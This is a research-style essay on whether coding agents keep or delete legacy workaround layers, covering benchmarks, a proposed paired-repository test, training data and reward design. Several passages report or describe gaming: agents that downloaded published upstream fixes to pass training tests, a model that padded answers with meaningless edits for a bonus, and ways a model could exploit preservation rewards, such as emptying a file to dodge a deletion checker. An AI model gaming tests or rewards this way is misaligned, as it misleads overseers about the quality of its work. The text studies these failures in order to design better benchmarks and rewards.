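"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" assumes that the robot knows how its world works, which it needs to know to tell what Alice arranged from what would have happened anyway. This is less of a problem in code, where the version history usually records the actual steps, so the agent does not have to imagine them. The researchers also chose the relevant features by hand, and the robot could infer that Alice cared about vases because broken vases were on its list. Likewise, a coding agent that never considers class memory cannot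 infer that Beam's developers wanted to save it.

The assumption that people act more or less sensibly is the weakest one for old code. If programmers are afraid to touch what they don't understand, as in the "lava flow" projects, a useless layer survives almost as easily as a vital one. Suppose a layer has a 30% chance of being live, and programmers have reworked the file around it several times. If 90% of live layers and 80% of dead ones would have survived those changes, the layer's survival raises the chance only to about 33%. If the team cleans up so carefully that only 20% of dead layers would have survived, the chance rises to 66%. An agent could check how often a team deletes old code before inferring much from what the team has kept.

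Survival also means little if nobody had an occasion to remove the layer. In one of the test rooms, the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, so the robot could infer nothing from finding it intact, and broke it. When the researchers did not tell the robot where Alice had started, it allowed for routes that passed the vase, and avoided the vase. A wrapper in a file that no one has opened for eight years is like the vase far from Alice's route. But if the file has changed every month and people have edited the lines on either side of the wrapper, somebody has probably looked at the wrapper and decided to leave it.

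Finally, the method finds only preferences that people have acted to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which everybody wants but nobody had to put there. Similarly, the monthly report came to depend on the sorting in `fetch_orders`, though nobody added the sorting for that purpose.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-made features and the known rules of the world with models learned from data. The resulting system could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single moment of somebody performing it. That removes two of the assumptions in principle, but a simulated body is very different from a repository that dozens of people and agents have edited for different reasons.

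### What a passing test run is worth

An agent can also delete the layer and run the tests. The more likely the tests were to catch a problem caused by the deletion, the more strongly a pass suggests that the layer did nothing.

Suppose again that a layer has a 30% chance of being live. If it is live, the tests would catch its removal 40% of the time and miss it the other 60%. If it is dead, they always pass. Out of 100 such layers, 30 are live, and the tests pass for 18 of those. They also pass for all 70 dead ones. So among the 88 passing runs, 18 involve a live layer:

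```text
P(live | tests pass) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.88 ≈ 0.20
```

The passing run lowers the chance from 30% to about 20%. In the earlier cost example, deleting the layer at that point would still cost about five times as much on average as keeping it. The result changes with the quality of the tests:

| Share of harmful removals that the tests would catch | Chance that the layer is live after they pass |
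|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 2% |

The tests would have to catch slightly more than nine in ten harmful removals to bring the chance below 4%, the point at which deletion became the better choice in that example. Rerunning the same tests does not help, because they would miss the same harmful removals.

An agent rarely knows the figure in the left-hand column, but it can often tell when the figure is close to zero. If no test runs the line, a pass is no evidence about it. Even a test that runs the line may never create the condition the layer guards against. Passing an ordinary test of Beam's `close()` would therefore not change the estimate. For `fetch_orders`, the agent could search the tests for a simulated dropped connection.

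### Where else an agent can look

The version history is the obvious place to start, since an agent can check it in a few seconds. Al Safwan and colleagues asked developers to break down the reason for a commit, and identified 15 parts. The easiest to find were who made the change, what they changed and where, all of which version control records automatically. Among the hardest were the alternatives the author had considered, the side effects and the constraints. Developers also seldom recorded how mature the code was, for instance that it was an experimental hack. Someone reading a workaround most needs to know the constraint and the maturity, for example that a retry loop is there because a service drops connections, and that it is temporary.

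Commit history that doesn't state the reason for a change can still help an agent guess it, but the guess is only grounds for looking further. A commit that adds retries to four unrelated calls looks like a response to an incident, while a retry added as part of a large new feature looks more like a precaution.

Bug reports are the next place to look. The developers Ko and colleagues observed searched them for hints about why code was the way it was, but some reports left out details needed to reproduce the failure. Venolia warns that archives of this kind are biased and full of errors. A report, like Flink's closed issue about leaking class loaders, is better evidence that a problem once existed than that it has gone away.

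If the agent suspects that a layer guards against a fault in a library, it can test the code with old versions of that library. For SciPy's workaround, it could remove the lock and run several threads at once, first with NumPy 1.8 and then with 1.9. If the fault appeared only with 1.8, the agent would have recovered the reason for the lock and the condition for deleting it, even if the code didn't mention a version number. A fault that depends on timing might take many runs to appear.

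Agents can do the set-up work for this. To build their benchmark, Paina and colleagues used coding agents to recreate the environments of all 20 projects with the library versions available in January 2025, and checked that each project's tests passed. But they had chosen projects that needed no internet access, special hardware or outside services. Many wrappers exist because of those things, and nobody can install last year's version of an outside service, such as another company's ordering system.

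The remaining option is to ask a person. Shah and colleagues suggest this for cases where the wishes a robot has inferred conflict with its instructions. A coding agent faces such a conflict when a user asks for a tidy-up but the code suggests that somebody wanted a line kept. Ko and colleagues observed developers consulting something or someone 302 times, and coworkers were the most common source, at 83. But questions interrupt people, and developers would soon tell an agent to stop if it asked about every odd line. In LaToza and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers said it was a serious problem that requests from teammates or managers made them switch tasks so often.

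It helps to ask about the present condition as well as the original reason. The user who wants Beam's shutdown code tidied has never heard of the Jackson cache, so "Why is this call here?" would get no useful answer. But the user, or whoever runs the clusters, can check a configuration file to answer "Do any of your Flink clusters load Flink's own copy of Jackson before the job's?" The agent can ask this only after working out from the code and the history what the call might be for. It can then record the answer next to the call, with the date and the name of the person who gave it, as part of the change it is already making.

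## How agents could be tested and trained to preserve intent

An agent that can find out what a layer is for may not do so while working on something else. To measure this, a benchmark would have to give the agent a workaround that the project still needs, withhold the reason for it, and check whether the agent keeps it while completing the task. No published benchmark seems to do that.

RepoClean comes closest to testing whether agents preserve intent, but the obsolete code that Yuan and colleagues asked agents to remove always made tests fail, and most obsolete wrappers and workarounds don't. Agents had to preserve whatever code the current version depended on, but none of it was selected for guarding against a rare failure.

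Another benchmark, from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can leave working code alone. It gave agents 200 tasks that needed no change, such as a report of a bug that somebody had already fixed. Five models in four harnesses made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling agents to reproduce the problem first helped, but then they also did nothing when a bug was only partly fixed. An agent checking an old workaround could make a similar mistake if it tried one supported version of a library, saw no failure, and deleted code that another version still needs.

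### What existing tests catch and miss

Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the final code passes a fixed set of tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used tests to decide which code to remove from patches that agents had written for real GitHub issues. The researchers undid each piece of code if the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones still passed without it. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded pieces, but only 46.3% of the removed pieces were unneeded. Most of the wrongly removed pieces did something that no test exercised. This is a serious problem for the proposal to treat any untested behaviour as unnecessary, although the experiment used newly written code and not old layers.

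*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults in solutions that had already passed. For each solution, a model listed the requirements in the task description and wrote tests for those the solution might violate. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the agent's solution failed it, and a second model agreed that the description called for the tested behaviour. The last column of the table gives the share of all attempts counted as solved before and after this audit.

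| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Share that violated a requirement | Solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

In one DeepSWE task, for example, the agent had to let users assign values to every second or third element of a list, in either direction. Its code passed the official tests, which only copied values from a different list. But the code wrote to the list while still reading from it, so reversing a list in place gave the wrong result.

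TestJack is less useful for requirements that nobody wrote down. If the description doesn't state a requirement, an agent's solution can fail on it only if at least half of the models met it. Otherwise TestJack counts the failure as a flaw in the description. Suppose six models add a new source to Beam's Flink runner, and five of them leave out the call that clears Jackson's cache. TestJack wouldn't count the omission against any of the five. That is fair to the models, since the request didn't mention the cache, but users would still get the memory leak. Yao and colleagues note that a model may understand an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because training on tests doesn't reward behaviour that the tests don't check.

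Agents also miss many requirements that users do state. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of model and harness on 358 repository tasks, each with about eight written requirements on how to do the work, such as which files to leave alone or what to report at the end. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but satisfied the whole checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. Its code passed the projects' tests in 43.6% of tasks, so in at least 24.6% of all tasks it produced working code but broke at least one requirement. The checklist is strict, since an omission from the final report counts as much as a broken interface.

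Agents did better at respecting limits on what they could change (66.6%) than at following a prescribed way of working (50.1%) or reporting what they had done (41.0%). When one step had to come before another, they followed the order 46.7% of the time on average. An instruction to investigate a workaround before editing it requires this kind of ordering, which is one of the things agents do least well.

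The researchers used a model to label why agents broke requirements in 20,726 failures. The labels were that the agent had not noticed the requirement in 38.2% of failures, had prioritized something else in 21.9%, had met the requirement only partly in 14.5%, and had lacked the ability in just 5.2%. These labels are guesses made after the event. If they are roughly right, reminding an agent of a requirement when it reaches the relevant code could help more than improving its programming skill.

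### A proposal: the same layer in two repositories

In a proposed test that nobody appears to have run, researchers would put the same layer into two copies of a project. The upstream bug would still exist in one copy, making the layer live, and would be fixed in the other, making the layer dead.

SciPy's lock around NumPy's Fourier routines would suit this test well. The live copy would support and install NumPy 1.8, which has the threading fault, and the dead copy would require NumPy 1.9, which doesn't. Everything else would be identical, including the file dates. The researchers would remove the version number from the lock's code because it would reveal the answer. But the agent must still be able to find out whether the lock is needed, or it could only guess. Here it can look up the installed version, or remove the lock and run several threads.

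Each pair would come in four versions with different clues. Each clue would be worded the same way in the live and dead copies, so the clue could explain the lock without revealing whether the project still needs it.

| Clue | What the agent is given | How it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | A sentence above the lock that describes the fault and names the affected versions | Compare the sentence with the versions the project supports |
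| History | The same sentence, but only in the message of the commit that added the lock | The same, if it looks at the history |
| Test | A visible test that uses several threads | Remove the lock and run the test |
| None | Only the code | Work out what the lock might prevent and try to reproduce it |

The agent would get one of two requests. "Simplify this module" would test whether it deletes the lock, and a request for a new function that needs the same Fourier routine would test whether it bypasses the lock. For the second request, leaving an obsolete lock in place would not count as an error, because the user did not ask for a clean-up. With 50 layers, two copies, four clues and two requests, each model would need 800 runs.

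After each run, a hidden test would try to reproduce the original failure. Before using a layer, the researchers would confirm that this test fails in the live copy without the layer and passes in the other three cases (live with the layer, dead with it and dead without it). Because the test checks behaviour, an agent that rewrote the lock in a different form would still get credit. The test passes whether or not the agent removed a dead lock, so a second check could test whether two threads can now use the fast routine at the same time. Searching the source for the word "lock" would be easier to fool.

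For the clean-up requests, the main score would be balanced accuracy:

```text
balanced accuracy =
    (share of live layers kept + share of dead layers removed) / 2
```

An agent that keeps 80% of live layers and 60% of dead ones has removed 40% of the dead ones, so it scores (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%. An agent that always keeps layers scores 50%, as does one that always deletes them. The researchers should also report the two percentages separately, because the score weights both kinds of mistake equally. The last two columns below apply the earlier cost example, in which losing a live layer costs 50,000 and keeping any layer costs 2,000.

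| Agent | Balanced accuracy | Average cost per layer if 4% are live | If 10% are live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always deletes | 50% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Keeps 80% of live and 60% of dead layers | 60% | 1,616 | 2,240 |
| Keeps 95% of live and 85% of dead layers | 55% | 1,808 | 1,970 |

If 10% of layers are live, the agent with the highest score costs more than one that never deletes anything. The more cautious agent in the last row scores lower but saves a little money. Small differences in score would also mean little, because with 50 pairs and one run on each copy, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

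Comparing agents' results with each clue would help decide between the three views of unexplained layers. If agents did as well with no clue as with a comment, there would be less reason to write comments for them. If they did well only with the comment, that would be much better evidence for writing reasons down than the experiments with context files. An agent that kept nearly everything in both copies would be preserving code out of habit, so its good record on live layers would be little evidence of good judgement.

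Researchers could take the layers from the published collections of workarounds in scientific Python and Apache projects. Models have probably seen those projects in training, so the researchers should rebuild each fault in a new project under different names. They could also add a simulated owner who answers questions about installations and versions but doesn't know why the layer exists.

### Examples to train on

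Version histories contain examples of code to keep and code to delete. If a developer deletes a layer and a colleague restores it after a failure, the code before the deletion is an example of a layer to keep. If a developer removes a workaround because the project now requires a fixed version of the library, the code just before the removal is an example of a workaround to delete. The same workaround a year earlier, when the project still supported the faulty version, is an example of one to keep. Training on the workaround from both dates would stop a model from learning that code that looks a certain way is always obsolete.

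Trainers would need to check the labels, since developers also revert changes for unrelated reasons and sometimes delete workarounds they still need. Where possible, trainers should test whether the failure occurs with the layer and without it. They should also remove the comments from some examples, because most workarounds researchers can find are documented, while the hardest cases have no documentation.

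Training on deletions alone would be a mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a small model on extra deletion examples, and it avoided deletion less often, but only about half of that improvement became correct edits. In most of the other half, the model deleted too much, which it did in 16.8% of tasks, up from 10.6%.

Some current training methods leave out the material that would teach an agent to investigate. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes building more than 100,000 environments for training a coding model. The team removed the version history so that the model couldn't find the answer there, rewrote vague bug reports as complete specifications, and dropped tasks whose descriptions were still ambiguous. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that removing tasks with unclear instructions makes test-based rewards more reliable. These are sensible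 precautions, but a model trained only on such tasks gets no practice in searching old commits for the reason behind a piece of code or in noticing a requirement that nobody stated.

A partial solution is to cut the commit history off at the date of the task, which keeps the commit that added a workaround and hides the one that removed it. Trainers would also need to restrict the agent's network access. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that downloaded a published fix from the upstream project and used it to pass the tests. Its developers responded by having another agent search the training environments for similar leaks. But an agent should check whether upstream has fixed the bug that a workaround addresses, so trainers would have to supply a copy of the upstream bug tracker as it stood on the date of the task.

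### Published attempts to reward quality

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For coding agents, the score usually depends on tests, so a passing solution that uses the team's wrapper scores no higher than a passing solution that doesn't.

Several developers have tried to reward more than that. *CodeMidas* (2026) mentions one method that scores a patch by its similarity to the developer's own, and another that scores it against criteria drawn from the codebase without running any tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes giving full marks only when both the project's existing tests and the new ones pass. When choosing examples for the model to imitate, its developers also marked down or removed successful runs that relied on shortcuts, and they list "bypassing existing repository mechanisms"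 among the faults they found. That is close to a penalty for going around an in-house wrapper. This step was one part of a large training process, so the model's overall results don't show how much it helped.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, tested a reward for quality more directly. A grading model compares all the attempts at a task, reads the repository, runs checks where it needs to, and ranks the attempts that passed. It starts from five scores:

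| Criterion | Weight | Example of good work | Example of bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% | Fixing the root cause | A workaround for the symptom |
| Precision | 25% | Changes in the right places | Redundant fallback code |
| Minimal change | 20% | Only the necessary edits | Unrelated refactoring |
| No side effects | 15% | Surrounding behaviour preserved | New risks in core code |
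| Consistency with the codebase | 10% | Reuse of existing abstractions | Ad hoc mechanisms |

The ranking then shifts credit between the successful attempts. Suppose three of six attempts pass. Ordinarily each pass would get a weight of 0.5 in training and each failure −0.5. If the grader assigns the passes factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4, their weights become about 0.67, 0.57 and 0.27. Their total stays at 1.5, so success as a whole counts for as much as before. When the researchers lowered the weights without restoring the total, the model's attempts grew much longer and its results became unstable.

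After 28 training steps, the model solved 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks, compared with 50.2% for one trained on tests alone. Part of that gap arose because the second model had fallen from 58.5% eight steps earlier. Claude Opus 5 rated the quality of both models' work on a sample of 30 tasks, giving the first an average of 4.03 out of 5 and the second 3.70. The ratings used the same five criteria as the reward, so they show that the first model learned to meet those criteria, but they don't show that its code was easier to maintain.

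An agent that bypassed a wrapper would lose points mainly for consistency, which has the lowest weight, although a score below 4 on any criterion also keeps an attempt out of the top group. Deleting a workaround that is still needed would count as a side effect if the grader noticed, but the grader has the same repository as the agent and may not know what the code prevents either. The first criterion could even discourage a good decision, because a workaround may be the agent's best option when the root cause is in somebody else's library.

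### Rewards for preserving intent, and how models could exploit them

A reward designed for in-house layers could combine four parts, none of which would be safe alone.

| Reward | What it encourages | How a model could exploit it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a hidden test of the old failure | Keeping live layers | Never deleting anything | Include as many dead layers as live ones |
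| Calling existing wrappers | Using a wrapper in new code | Calling the wrapper and ignoring the result | Trigger the failure and see whether the new code survives it |
| A penalty for keeping dead layers | Cleaning up | Renaming or disabling the layer, or deleting every layer | Check what the program does, and penalise lost protection more heavily |
| Credit for a well-placed question | Consulting the owner | Asking about everything | Charge for each question, and give no credit if the repository holds the answer |

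In RepoReuse, Ma and colleagues count a function as reused if the new code calls it at all. That works as a measurement, but a model rewarded for such calls could add pointless ones. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a similar problem. A model given a bonus for proposing several good edits at once learned to pad its answers with meaningless ones, such as trivial comments. The bonus already required a minimum quality score from another model, so adding a quality check does not always prevent padding.

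Checks for deletion have gaps too. In the experiment where a commercial checker warned agents about deleted files, Wynter found nine runs that still ended without the feature. The checker reported the deletion in six of them, but the agent didn't restore the code. In one of the others, the agent emptied the file and left it in place, which the checker didn't count as a deletion. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to evade the check, but training would reinforce emptying files if doing so raised the score.

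How sure an agent should be before it acts alone depends on the penalty for asking a question. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and asking deducts 0.2 but always leads to the correct decision. Asking then earns 0.8, while an agent that is 60% sure can expect only 0.6 if it decides alone. It should therefore ask whenever it is less than 80% sure. With a penalty of 0.05, it would ask whenever it was less than 95% sure, which would soon annoy its users. The calculation only works if the agent can judge its own certainty, and models have so far been poor at judging whether finished code is correct.

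### Instructions that pull in different directions

A team can also change what an agent does through its instructions, without any training, though some instructions have much larger effects than others. When Xu and Wu added a sentence giving existing code priority over outdated context files, the rewrites that had removed a median of 198 lines each stopped, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. When Ebrahimi and colleagues explicitly told models to delete the code and not to work around it, success rates changed by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

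Reasonable instructions can also conflict when an agent reaches an old layer. "Follow the existing code" protects a workaround whether or not it is still needed. "Keep changes small" discourages an agent from deleting a layer but does not require it to use the layer in new code. "Reuse existing helpers" and "avoid workarounds" contradict each other when the helper is a workaround. Ranking the instructions helps only partly. In tasks where two requirements conflicted and the prompt ranked them, Zhu and colleagues found that agents upheld the more important one 64.0% of the time.

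A team could avoid some of these conflicts by writing about layers specifically. The following wording is a suggestion that nobody has tested:

```text
- In new code, call outside services through our own wrappers.
- Remove a workaround only if I asked for a clean-up and you have shown
  that its problem cannot occur on any version or set-up we support.
- If you cannot show that, leave it in place and name it in your summary.
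```

The second line lets the agent remove dead layers but makes it responsible for showing that they are dead. It also requires the agent to do steps in order, and the third line depends on the agent reporting accurately. Agents often failed at both in ANCHOR. If losing a layer would do serious damage, a team should therefore add a test that fails when the layer's protection is gone.
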